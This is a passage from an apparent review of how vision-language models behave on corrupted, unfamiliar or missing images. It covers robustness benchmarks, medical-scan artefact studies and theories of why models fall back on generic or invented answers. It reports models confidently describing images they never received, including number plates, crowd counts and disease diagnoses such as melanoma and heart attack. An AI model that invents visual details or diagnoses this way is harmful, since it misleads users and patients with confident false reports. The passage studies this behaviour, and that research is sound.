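The drop in accuracy varied more between models on the detector's hard samples, from 6 points for Gemini to 33 for LLaVA-NeXT, than on the *OODBench* items, where it ranged from 12 to 28 points. Models that lost more on one set tended to lose less on the other (a correlation of −0.65), whereas repeated draws of the detector's hard samples gave correlations above 0.9 with each other. Only 206 of the 5,079 *OODBench* objects were also among the detector's hard samples, which is about 4%, although the paper prints 0.0406%.

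This shows that the items are not the ones that are hard for a detector. But the objection is that they are the ones that are hard for CLIP and BLIP-2, which the comparison doesn't test. Selecting items by agreement between two models would itself favour items that many models get wrong, which could explain why the drops vary less. With only nine models, the negative correlation is also uncertain (p = 0.059). The average drop, calculated from the published accuracies, is about 19 points on both sets, so accuracy falls no further on the supposedly unfamiliar items than on the merely difficult ones.

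Two design choices also relied on how badly models performed. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.05 partly because it gave the widest gap between the simple and hard sets for Llama-3.2-Vision. They chose two scoring models after finding that accuracy was lowest with two, and took the low accuracy as a sign that the selection was closest to truly out-of-distribution data. That reasoning assumes what the benchmark is supposed to test.

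The selection does not depend much on CLIP itself, though. Replacing CLIP and BLIP-2 with two other scoring models changed the accuracy of four tested models by about 2 points or less. LLaVA-NeXT, which uses CLIP as its image encoder, also had the smallest drop of the ten models. If the benchmark consisted mainly of images that CLIP in particular handles badly, LLaVA-NeXT should have had the largest drop.

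Lin and colleagues also looked for more direct evidence in the training data. They applied the same selection rules to COCO's training images and searched the captions, conversations and other annotations that 50 open models had learned from. For 49 models, they concluded that at most 5% of the selected objects appeared in the text that accompanied the image. For 27 models, they could lower that limit to 2%. This supports the idea that models had seen these objects without learning to name them in those pictures. They infer that at least 89% of comparable models would meet the 5% limit, but that calculation treats the models as independent, even though the 50 include seven sizes of InternVL2.5. The search also covers only COCO, so it can't rule out that a model learned about half-hidden books from billions of other images.

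The argument is weaker for GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data is secret. The evidence that the items are out-of-distribution for these models is that their accuracy falls about as much as it does for two open models, InternVL2 and InternVL2.5, which have the largest drops in the table. This reasoning is circular, because the fall in accuracy is also the effect being measured.

*OODBench* is therefore good evidence that models of this generation often overlooked inconspicuous or odd objects in ordinary scenes, which would matter for a self-driving car. The drop in accuracy of 22 to 33 points is best read as the combined effect of difficulty and unfamiliarity, though how much each contributed is unknown.

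### The same image, altered

A cleaner test compares results on the same images before and after they are altered. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) altered the images in two multiple-choice tests and left the questions and answer keys unchanged. They used 42 kinds of corruption at three levels of severity, plus seven that are either on or off, such as turning the image upside down, for a total of 133 settings. Nine open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families, had to reply with a single letter.

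The table gives average drops on 869 questions from MMBench, a general test of perception and reasoning. The averages for enlarging and elastic distortion come from the published results for each model.

| Change to the image | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|
| Enlarging, high severity (sixfold) | 30.7 |
| Elastic distortion, high severity | 25.3 |
| Upside down | 10.3 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
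| Glass blur, low severity | 8.1 |
| Mirror image | 6.9 |
| Greyscale | 3.2 |
| Brightness cut to a tenth, high severity | 1.6 |
| Automatic contrast | 0.0 |

Glass blur imitates the view through textured glass. At low severity the picture still looks fairly normal to a person, but it lowered accuracy five times as much as cutting the brightness to a tenth. The breakdown by family gives a drop of 4.0 points for the Qwen3-VL models on the dark images, which is difficult to reconcile with an average of 1.6, but glass blur still lowered their accuracy more, by 7.0 points. Heavy JPEG compression lowered their accuracy by only 0.3 points.

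Most low-severity corruptions barely affected accuracy. Of the 378 combinations of a model and a low-severity corruption, 304 lowered accuracy by at most one point and two lowered it by more than ten. An average over all corruptions would therefore look reassuring but hide the few large drops.

Some of the larger drops may come from the scoring rather than from model errors. Turning a picture upside down changes the right answer to a question about what is at the top, and inverting the colours changes the right answer to a question about colour. Glass blur and brightness changes don't have this effect. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answer key, so a model that described the altered image correctly could be marked wrong.

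### Why severity does not measure unfamiliarity

Researchers rank the severity of a corruption by how bad the image looks at each value of a setting, such as the width of a blur. How unfamiliar the image is depends on what was in the training data. Dark photographs and compressed files are common on the web, and Li, Klein and colleagues easily found the standard corruptions in a public web collection. A very dark photograph may therefore be closer to a model's training data than one with slight glass blur.

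This explanation fits the results, but Saxena and colleagues did not measure how often each corruption occurs in the training data. They suggest a different cause. Most of these models cut an image into small patches before encoding it, and glass blur or elastic distortion disturbs the arrangement of pixels inside the patches, while a brightness change leaves it intact. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

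Even within a single type of corruption, higher severity does not always reduce accuracy more. Glass blur reduced the InternVL3.5 models' accuracy by 9.8 points at low severity, 8.3 at medium and 7.1 at high. Glass blur displaces neighbouring pixels and also smooths them. The severity setting controls the smoothing, and stronger smoothing may hide some of the displacement, which could explain the smaller drops.

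Across all corruptions, at least one higher severity reduced accuracy less than a lower one in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro, which tests specialist knowledge with ten options per question. These percentages probably overstate the problem because they count even tiny reversals. The MMMU-Pro sample had 532 questions, so each question is worth 0.19 points, and a handful can reverse the order when a corruption has almost no effect.

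The effect of a corruption also depends on how much a model needs the image. Removing the image altogether lowered accuracy by 47 points on MMBench but by only 12 on MMMU-Pro, so most of what the models could do on MMMU-Pro came from the text. Saxena and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the loss from removing the image:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the image)

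On this measure, enlarging images sixfold removed 66% of the benefit of having an image on MMBench. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, the average loss across all corruptions was slightly negative, meaning the model did marginally better with damaged images than with clean ones. This is better evidence that the model makes little use of the images than that it is robust.

A stronger model can lose more accuracy. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35% on clean MMMU-Pro images when it answered directly, and its worst drop was 9 points. The version that reasons before answering scored 50%, but its worst drop was 23 points. Size alone made little difference in the Qwen3-VL family. The models with 4 and 30 billion parameters each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 3.8% of the MMBench settings.

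### Medical scans

Medical images vary with the scanner, the hospital and the patient's movements. In *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026) studied variation between hospitals in four public collections of chest X-rays. They tested image and text encoders, not models that write answers, so their results apply only to the first step in turning an image into text.

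In one study, image encoders trained on diagnoses from one chest X-ray collection, NIH ChestXray14, had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.88 on another, CheXpert. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. The higher values came from encoders first trained on unlabelled chest X-rays instead of labelled everyday photographs. The results show that much of the visual information carried over, but we can't calculate how far performance fell without a matching score on NIH images.

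The connection between images and text was much weaker. After training on pairs from PadChest, a Spanish collection, the encoders had to find the text belonging to each image among 6,800 entries from OpenI. The right entry was among the top ten for about 0.2% of the images, compared with 0.15% by chance. The encoders managed only about 0.25% on PadChest itself, where chance was 0.07%, so they had hardly learned to match individual images with texts even before the change of hospital. The test was also strict, since several images can share the same text and only one entry counted as right.

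Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested complete models on brain MRI, chest X-rays and OCT, a type of retinal scan, using 100 healthy and 100 diseased images of each. They distorted the images with noise, motion, uneven brightness, rotation or cropping, either weakly enough that the images were still readable or so strongly that they considered diagnosis impossible. The models, most of them from 2024, were GPT-4o, two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.2 11B and two medical models, MedGemma and BiomedCLIP. BiomedCLIP gives only probabilities for fixed categories.

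| Type of scan | Average accuracy, original images | Relative change with weak artefacts | Share of strong artefacts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal OCT | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

The changes are relative, so they amount to roughly 2, 5 and 6 percentage points. These drops are small compared with those in *OODBench*, but accuracy started only 10 to 15 points above the 50% expected from guessing, so it had little room to fall. Some individual results were much worse than the averages. With noise added to chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP's accuracy fell from 76% to 47%.

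Weak artefacts sometimes improved accuracy. Cropping raised the newer Claude model's accuracy on brain scans to 74%, a relative gain of 13%, probably because it removed empty background around the head. On chest X-rays, the Claude models found more of the diseased cases but were less accurate overall. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the models mistook artefacts for lesions, which would be a form of spurious addition. When MedGemma had to reason step by step about chest X-rays, its conclusion contradicted its reasoning for 20% of the original images and 43% of those with weak motion artefacts.

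The researchers also used photographs of the retina with natural defects, so the results are less likely to come only from artificial damage. MedGemma's accuracy fell by 41% in relative terms on the imperfect but readable photographs, but it flagged 78% of the unreadable ones, more than any other model tested.

### When refusals count as errors

How often a model reported a bad image depended heavily on the prompt. On brain scans with one type of strong artefact, the newer Claude model flagged 63% when it could answer freely and 5% when the prompt told it to output only a category, such as "diseased" or "normal". The 5% figure is weak evidence of whether the model could recognise the damage, because the prompt left no proper way to report it. The older Claude model flagged none of the strongly rotated brain scans but 94.5% of those with strong noise. A rotated scan still shows most of the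 same tissue, so failing to call it unreadable is not clearly a mistake.

Giving the model more freedom in how it answered could also lower its score. On chest X-rays with weak motion artefacts, GPT-4o's sensitivity, the share of diseased images it labelled as diseased, fell from 0.81 with the restricted prompt to 0.33 with a prompt to reason step by step. Cheng and colleagues attribute such declines to GPT-4o's safeguards, which they say made it refuse more often when it had to explain its reasoning. They sorted the replies by hand into normal, abnormal, poor image quality, and refusal or referral to a specialist, but counted everything except a clear diagnosis as wrong when calculating accuracy and sensitivity.

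The drop from 0.81 to 0.33 therefore reflects both how often GPT-4o declined to diagnose and how well it diagnosed when it did answer. Suppose it declined to diagnose 50 of 100 diseased X-rays and recognised disease in 33 of the other 50. Its sensitivity would be 33% by the study's rule, which counts refusals as misses, and 66% on the images it did diagnose. A clinic that needs an answer for every patient might reasonably prefer the first number. Cheng and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a refusal is of little use in diagnosis, but they acknowledge that it may underestimate what the model can do.

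The same rule can make it look as if degrading images improves accuracy. Adding uneven brightness to brain scans raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 8.9% in relative terms, which the researchers say may be because it refused fewer of the altered images.

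## Why does an unfamiliar input lead to generic or invented text?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a model outputs a stock phrase for one unfamiliar image and an invented detail for another. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and text-only language models. The language prior is the main exception, since several groups have tested it directly on vision-language models.

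### Falling back on the average answer

Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is that a neural network has a default output and moves towards it as inputs become less like its training data. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, call this default the optimal constant solution. It is the single prediction that gives the lowest average loss over the training data when the network ignores its input. For N training examples with right answers y₁ to y_N and a loss function L, it is

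f* = the f that minimises (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, f* is simply the share of each label in the training data. Suppose a model learned from yes-or-no questions of which 60% had the answer "yes". If it gives "yes" the same probability q every time, its average loss is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest where 0.6 / q = 0.4 / (1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. The loss there is 0.673, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 1.85 at q = 0.99. The model then assigns the same probabilities as a person who knows only the proportions would, but the user may not see this uncertainty. A system that outputs the most probable answer will output "yes" for every unfamiliar input, while one that samples from the probabilities will output "yes" 60% of the time. On a test with the same proportions, choosing the most probable answer would be right 60% of the time and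 sampling 52%.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on seven image datasets and one of product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the networks' predictions were to f*. This held for three loss functions and for both convolutional networks and transformers. Networks that predicted a variance as well as a mean gave larger variances on unfamiliar inputs, as expected if predictions move toward f*. This counts against the alternative explanation that unfamiliar inputs merely shrink all of a network's outputs, which would also make a classifier's probabilities more even.

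The result for text is weaker. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the product reviews that the model had misclassified. A model is probably less certain about its mistakes, so its predictions might have been nearer to f* even on familiar reviews.

Their explanation starts from the fact that each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then adds a constant, the bias. After training, the weights respond strongly in only a few directions, largely those that the training examples occupy. An unfamiliar input falls partly outside these directions, so the product is smaller. The signal shrinks further at each layer until the biases determine most of the output. When the researchers set the signal in a late layer to zero, leaving only the biases, the output was close to f*.

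There is also a proof, but it covers only simplified networks, and the learned bias approximates f* only if the training examples closest to the decision boundary have the same mix of labels as the rest.

They found two exceptions. Adversarial images, which an algorithm had altered to mislead a digit classifier, moved the classifier's predictions further from f*. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated age. Its estimates rose as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat rough texture as wrinkles. In both cases the internal signal grew instead of shrinking. An unfamiliar input can therefore still produce a specific and confident error if it contains something the network has learned to respond to.

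The default output also depends on what the network learned to predict. A standard classifier has no label for abstaining, so its default output f* can't be an abstention. Kang and colleagues trained another network, on ten classes of image, to predict the reward for each choice: +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming a class without looking at the image earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, which is worse than 0, so the best constant choice is to abstain. This network abstained more often as the researchers added noise.

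### From labels to sentences

A language model is also a classifier, since it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. But when the image is unreadable, the model still has the question and the words generated so far, which are usually familiar. The best prediction that ignores only the image is therefore the distribution of training answers to that question, P(y | T), which is close to the language prior. The two explanations may thus describe much the same behaviour in a multimodal model, although Kang and colleagues did not test any model that writes sentences.

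The closest parallel comes from text-only models. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found that less certain next-token distributions were closer to the overall token frequencies in a corpus. This is partly expected, because token frequencies are spread over many tokens, so any spread-out distribution tends to be closer to them. But the study also found individual neurons that push the output towards or away from these frequencies. Token frequencies alone would produce mostly words like "the", so a model still needs some context to write a fluent but generic sentence.

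*Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) compared real and generated reports for 1,564 chest CT scans. The most common real report occurred 13 times (0.8%), while the multimodal model CT-CHAT produced the same report of a normal chest for nearly one scan in three. A model that ignored the scans and drew reports at their real frequencies would repeat the most common one only 0.8% of the time, so falling back on the average can't be the whole explanation. The model may repeat itself because it chooses the most likely words at each step, so even a modest bias toward normal findings produces the same report again and again.

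A constant answer can have causes other than an unfamiliar input. In *InspectVLM*, Wallace, Corley and Lwowski (2025) fine-tuned a vision-language model on drone photographs of roofs, solar panels and wind turbines. From the fourth pass through the training data onwards, the model always answered "yes". They blame fixed prompts, a small set of possible answers, unbalanced classes and repetitive examples.

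### What hard training examples teach

Language models first learn from a large body of text and are then fine-tuned on example answers. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that a model's default output for unfamiliar inputs comes mainly from fine-tuning examples that it lacks the knowledge to answer. The model can't work out the right answers to these examples from what it already knows, but it can reduce its loss by learning what kind of answer they usually have. In their account, the default is the single prediction that would give the lowest average loss if the model used it for every unfamiliar example, counting only those examples.

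Researchers tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a text-only model from 2023, on two versions of a multiple-choice exam. In the first version, the right answers were spread evenly over A to D. In the second, the unfamiliar examples had only B or C as the right answer. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

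In one experiment, a model was trained on trivia questions, with the answers to unfamiliar examples replaced by "I don't know". The trained model gave this answer more often as questions became less familiar. A comparison model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to examples at random, and how often it abstained did not depend on familiarity. The effect therefore depended on which examples had the "I don't know" label.

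Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of example answers, gave similar results. A right answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3, so a blind guess among four options would score 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75 on average. The model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored −3, and increasingly abstained when abstaining scored 0.

The same choice affects longer text. When asked about the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an ordinary fine-tuned model invented a small yellow dog and a boy called Jimmy. A model trained with a reward that avoided overrating unfamiliar claims gave one short sentence about puppets, which was much closer to generic filler.

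By the same logic, training on captions that mention things too small for its encoder to resolve might teach a vision-language model to invent details, but these experiments did not include images. Questions counted as unfamiliar if the original model tended to get them wrong, so the experiments, like *OODBench*, didn't separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. The theory also describes wholly unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones, which are probably more common.

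### The language prior

If an image provides little evidence, the question has more influence on the answer. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, express this using Bayes' rule. For an image v, a question q and two possible answers a and b,

log [P(a | v, q) / P(b | v, q)] = e + π₀

The prior π₀ is the log-odds of answer a over answer b without the image. The evidence from the image is e = log [P(v | a, q) / P(v | b, q)]. When the image fits both answers equally well, e is zero and the prior alone determines which answer is more likely.

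Suppose an image shows a pirate with an eagle on one shoulder, and the question asks what is sitting there. Without the image, the model assigns "parrot" four times the probability of "eagle", so π₀ = −1.39 for "eagle". A clear image with evidence e = 3 raises the probability of "eagle" to 83%. If blur reduces the evidence to 1, the probability is only 40%, and with no evidence it is 20%. "Parrot" is a fluent and sensible reply, so the user can't tell from the text that the image had little influence.

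Barua and colleagues tested how four open models combine evidence by asking them 2,765 questions, each with an image and a text passage that supported different answers. They blurred the image, replaced words in the passage or did both. When both sources were damaged, a weighted sum of the evidence from each source plus the prior explained 80% to 86% of the variance in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's. A rule of always following the more decisive source explained only 45% to 61%, so the models seem to blend the evidence. The weighted sum assumes that the image and passage are independent given the answer. It also compares only two answers, so it can't show whether a model would have declined or given another answer.

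*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested models on images that contradict their expectations, such as the pirate with the eagle. Even when the images were clear, the 11 open models chose the answer shown in the image only 64% to 82% of the time. Blurring the image and strengthening the model's expectation each lowered this share in nearly every model, and the effect of one did not noticeably depend on the other. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also became less likely to follow the image as its quality fell.

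However, image clarity and prior strength together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in outcomes on new cases, so the prior influences answers but doesn't reliably predict any single one. This may be partly because overall blur only roughly measures the relevant evidence. When the researchers restored only the object that contradicted the prior in a heavily blurred image, the share of answers that followed the image rose by 10 to 35 percentage points. Restoring an equal area elsewhere changed little.

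The way a model prepares images also affects how it responds to blur. Three of the models shrink every image to a small fixed size, which removes most of the blur from a larger original. Blurring the full-size image had almost no effect on them, but blurring the shrunken image had a clear effect. A test that damages only the full-size image may therefore make such models look more robust than they are.

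Information can also fail to get from the encoder to the language model. According to *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), a vision model and a language model may each recognise the concept of a zebra, but the combined model may still fail on zebras if the connector's training data contained no zebras. The language model then gets little usable evidence even from a clear image.

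Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, argue that the prior can win even when a model has recognised the relevant facts. One of their tasks was to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach" for a picture in which the women play soccer and the men play volleyball. They measured the strength of the prior, using text alone, as

P(model's text-only word) / [P(model's text-only word) + P(right word)]

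In all five models tested, accuracy was lower when the prior was stronger. Four of the models also answered separate questions about the pictures where they had followed the prior instead of the image. They correctly confirmed that the right activity was present in 64% to 93% of cases, but rejected false statements about who was doing what in only 16% to 30%. The right answer was always "yes" to the first kind of question and "no" to the second, so a tendency to answer "yes" could produce much of this pattern. It may not explain all of it, because the models rejected 53% to 61% of the false statements about pictures where they had overcome the prior.

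An answer from the prior can also be right. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (2025) distinguishes questions that require the image from those that can be answered from the text alone. Some questions that seem to require an image can be partly answered without it. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) tested estimates of size and distance. On photographs from everyday settings, no open vision-language model given the image beat ChatGPT 5.5 without it.

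### Repetition, degenerate text and fabrication

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) describe three fallback behaviours of text-only models that run out of facts: repeating an earlier sequence, producing degenerate text that follows a pattern with small changes, and inventing plausible facts. Many of their prompts asked for more items than exist, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings.

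How a model fell back depended on its strength. In the Pythia family, whose eight sizes share the same training data, small models mostly repeated themselves and larger ones invented more. One 6.9-billion-parameter model mainly repeated facts early in training, then later produced more correct facts and more inventions. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, usually shifted models further from repetition towards invention.

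When asked about people who don't exist, models with fewer than a billion parameters fabricated about 15% of their answers, while larger models fabricated over 30%. None of the models abstained. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B was a partial exception to the wider pattern, since it often stopped early or changed the subject. It gave fewer facts of every kind, but about the same share of them were invented.

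Within a single long output, the order was reversed, with correct facts first, then fabrications, then repetition. Sampling words at random instead of always choosing the most likely one reduced repetition but increased fabrication, which is harder for users to notice.

The prompts probably encouraged this behaviour. A numbered list that follows a claim that 25 items exist has no natural place to say that there are only five. But the models still fabricated when the researchers tried prompts without a fixed number and with examples of abstaining. These models date from 2024 or earlier and received no images. A multimodal model with a stronger language component might invent more convincing details from the same poor image, but this study did not test that.

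### Pressure to give an answer

A prompt can also rule out the best reply. Suppose a model is given a picture of random lines and assigns a probability of 3% to "normal", 1% to "abnormal" and 96% to replies that correctly say the picture is not an ECG. If the prompt permits only "normal" or "abnormal", the model is forced to choose between them, and "normal" gets 75% of the remaining probability.

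Real instructions change the probabilities less neatly, but the effect can be large. For example, Qwen 2.5 3B classified random lines as a normal ECG, and one Claude model rarely flagged damaged brain scans when it had to name a category.

Training can create similar pressure without such a prompt. Nguyen and colleagues compared the scores of the most likely first token of an answer and the most likely first token of an abstention. In ten models tested on text questions, the answer token scored higher on an average of 27% of unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. Components in earlier layers pushed the models towards answering, while later components pushed them towards abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the result. This happened even though the models carried some information about which questions were unanswerable.

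This pressure helps explain why a model answers at all, but not why it answers "normal" rather than "abnormal". The language prior or the mix of training answers could explain that.

### Effective mutual information

Oh and colleagues take a more general approach and measure how much a model's answers depend on its inputs. Their starting point is mutual information:

I_model = H(average of P(y | x) over inputs) − average of H(P(y | x)) over inputs

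Here x is an image with its question, y is the model's answer and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. I_model is high when answers differ between inputs but the model is sure of each one. Because some subjects allow more varied answers than others, Oh and colleagues subtract the mutual information between the inputs and the reference answers:

EMI = I_model − I_reference

The result is called effective mutual information (EMI). Suppose half the right answers on a test are "yes" and half are "no", and each input fully determines its answer. I_reference is then 1 bit, and a perfect model has an EMI of 0. A model that falls back on the same probabilities for every input, 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no", has an entropy of 0.97 bits in both terms of the first formula. Its I_model is therefore 0 and its EMI is −1.

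A model that always gave the opposite of the right answer would also have an EMI of 0, because its answers would still depend perfectly on the inputs. The proof that connects EMI to human-style preferences excludes this case by assuming that the model's answers have almost the same distribution as the right ones. That assumption is least likely to hold for unfamiliar inputs. A model that ignores the image can also raise its EMI by answering different questions differently, because x includes the question.

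The main theorem limits how far EMI can fall between familiar data P and shifted data Q. In its simpler form,

EMI(P) − EMI(Q) ≤ Ĥ × [√D(P_v, Q_v) + √D(P_t, Q_t)] + 8Δ^(1/4)

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The subscripts v and t stand for images and text, and Ĥ is the largest combined entropy of the reference and model answers for any input. Δ reflects how much the overall mix of model answers differs from the mix of reference answers in the two datasets.

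This version assumes that the shift doesn't change the relation between images and questions or the right answer to each pair. A general version drops these assumptions and adds terms for such changes, but the experiments tested the simpler version.

Oh and colleagues tested four LLaVA models, now several generations old, on 34 artificial and 27 natural shifts. The artificial shifts used blur, frost, typing errors or replaced words, and the natural ones used less familiar photographs or translated questions. The researchers compared effective mutual information (EMI) with the win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The rank correlations between the two measures were 0.65 to 0.79 for artificial shifts and 0.46 to 0.72 for natural ones. The estimated fall in EMI correlated with its theoretical limit at 0.75 for artificial shifts and 0.57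 for natural ones.

These correlations support the general claim that larger shifts go with less relevant answers, but they don't show that the limit is close to the actual fall in EMI. If Δ were 0.01, its last term would be about 2.5 even without a shift, whereas a yes-or-no answer carries at most 0.69 in the same units (natural logarithms). EMI also doesn't distinguish a generic phrase from unrelated text, since both can reduce it by the same amount.

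### Where the explanations disagree

| Proposed cause | Predicted output for an unreadable image | What should change the output |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal constant solution | Generic filler or the same forced answer every time | The mix of training answers |
| Unfamiliar fine-tuning examples | Invented details or "I don't know", depending on the example answers | New answers for those examples |
| Language prior | A forced answer or spurious addition that is typical for the question | A different question |
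| Fallback behaviours | Repetition or degenerate text from weaker models, fabrication from stronger ones | Model strength or output length |
| Pressure to answer | A forced answer in the requested format | Permission to decline |

If predictions approach the overall mix of training answers, the model should usually become less certain as images get worse, but the language prior can make it more certain. In the pirate example, the model gives "parrot" a probability of 60% when the image is moderately blurred and 80% when the remaining visual evidence is removed. A low confidence score would then be an unreliable warning that the image is unreadable.

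The explanations also differ about stronger models. The fallback experiments suggest that these models invent more, whereas Kang and colleagues' 2024 results suggest that the answers used in fine-tuning can make a model either invent or abstain. Recent models differ greatly in how often they decline to answer, as Kalai and colleagues found with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which fits the second explanation better.

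Unrelated content is the hardest output to explain, because both an answer from the language prior and a forced answer should at least fit the question. Kang and colleagues suggest that models produce nonsense when a request is unlike anything in fine-tuning, and plausible falsehoods when the request has a familiar form but concerns unfamiliar facts, though their experiments covered only requests of a familiar form. If they are right, an ordinary question about a blurred photograph should mostly lead to invention, while an unfamiliar signal in an unfamiliar format could lead to unrelated text.

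## What do models answer when the image is missing?

When a model is asked about an image it never received, any visual detail in its reply is invented. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked leading models of late 2025 such questions and found that most replies described the missing image as though it were there. They call such a reply a mirage if it neither expresses uncertainty nor mentions that the image is missing. Unlike an ordinary hallucination, which adds a false detail to a real image, a mirage invents the whole image. Similar failures occur with other inputs, as when a model interprets an ECG it never received or transcribes speech from silence.

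### The Phantom-0 test

Phantom-0 consists of 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin lesions, birds, circuit diagrams and number plates. Every question refers to an image, as in "What is the license plate number shown?", but the researchers sent only the text, with no system prompt. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

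The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details of missing images over 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas number plate, BYR 3342, and reported exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked about a missing tissue slide, GPT-5 identified the tissue as kidney, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified it as heart muscle.

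The judge's rule can produce both false negatives and false positives. The reply "Perhaps a hairline fracture" would not count as a mirage, although it describes an X-ray that doesn't exist. A confident reply with general advice about fractures would count as one, even if it described no image.

The mirage rate also depends on the prompt. Evaluators often tell models to base their statements on the visual evidence. This instruction raised the rate for all but one model, and most models then reached 90% to 100%. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. Models noticed the missing image more often in ordinary chat interfaces, but adding that line produced similar rates there.

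A question about "the license plate shown" presumes that there is an image, and a line stating that one is attached is a false claim that the model has some reason to trust. Going along with what a user presumes is often helpful, so a high rate of invented descriptions under these prompts doesn't show that a model can't detect that the image is missing. But a real system might include the same line when an upload fails, and the user would then get an invented description with no sign of the failure.

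OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports an earlier test that varied the pressure on models to answer. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and counted how often each model tried to answer.

| Model | Strict output rules | Lenient output rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 88.8% | 54% |

Strict rules included instructions such as "Only output an integer". OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.2 put these instructions ahead of abstaining. That explains only part of the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, because the rate under lenient rules also rose by 20 points. GPT-5.1 answered about a third of the questions under either set of rules, so a strict format doesn't affect every model.

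### Invented diagnoses

In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a mole, an ECG, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They told the model that one image was attached, but attached none. They ran each request 200 times, changing only the random seed, which affects how the model samples its words.

"Normal" and "no diagnosis found" were among the most common results. The second category combined empty replies, safety refusals and replies that noted the missing image. Taken together, diagnoses of disease were much more common than normal findings. They included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

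Most moles are harmless, so the model was not simply reproducing how often each condition occurs in the population. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, suggest that it instead reflects which images people collect. They suppose that a model without an image v averages over the images that would usually accompany the question q:

P(a | q, no image) = Σ P(a | q, v) × P(v | q)

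If 70% of the ECGs that usually accompany a request for a diagnosis show disease, and the model would recognise it in all of them, the model would invent a disease 70% of the time when the ECG is missing. Disease would be overrepresented because people tend to photograph and publish what is noteworthy. This is an assumption about how the model behaves, and the researchers did not measure how often the images in Gemini's training data show disease.

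The wording may also have contributed, since someone who asks for a "final diagnosis" often suspects that something is wrong. The experiment covered only one model, and a bias towards disease may not be general. For example, GPT-5 invented a normal chest X-ray on Phantom-0, and CT-CHAT's stock report for real CT scans also described a normal chest.

### Accuracy without images

A mirage can contain the right answer, because the text of a question often gives clues. To measure how much of a benchmark score models can get this way, Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score:

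mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

Without images, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 829 of the 1,730 questions in MMMU-Pro (47.9%). With images, its accuracy was 76.0%, so its mirage score, the ratio of the two accuracies, was 63%. Four models tested on six benchmarks kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

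These percentages include lucky guesses. The MMMU-Pro questions in this study had four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. Dividing that by GPT-5.1's 76.0% accuracy with images gives a mirage score of 33%. Subtracting 25 points from its accuracy both with and without images lowers its score from 63% to 45%. Guessing has a larger effect on VQA-RAD, a set of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model were 75% accurate with those images, guessing at random without them would give it a mirage score of 67%. This may be one reason mirage scores were so high on medical benchmarks.

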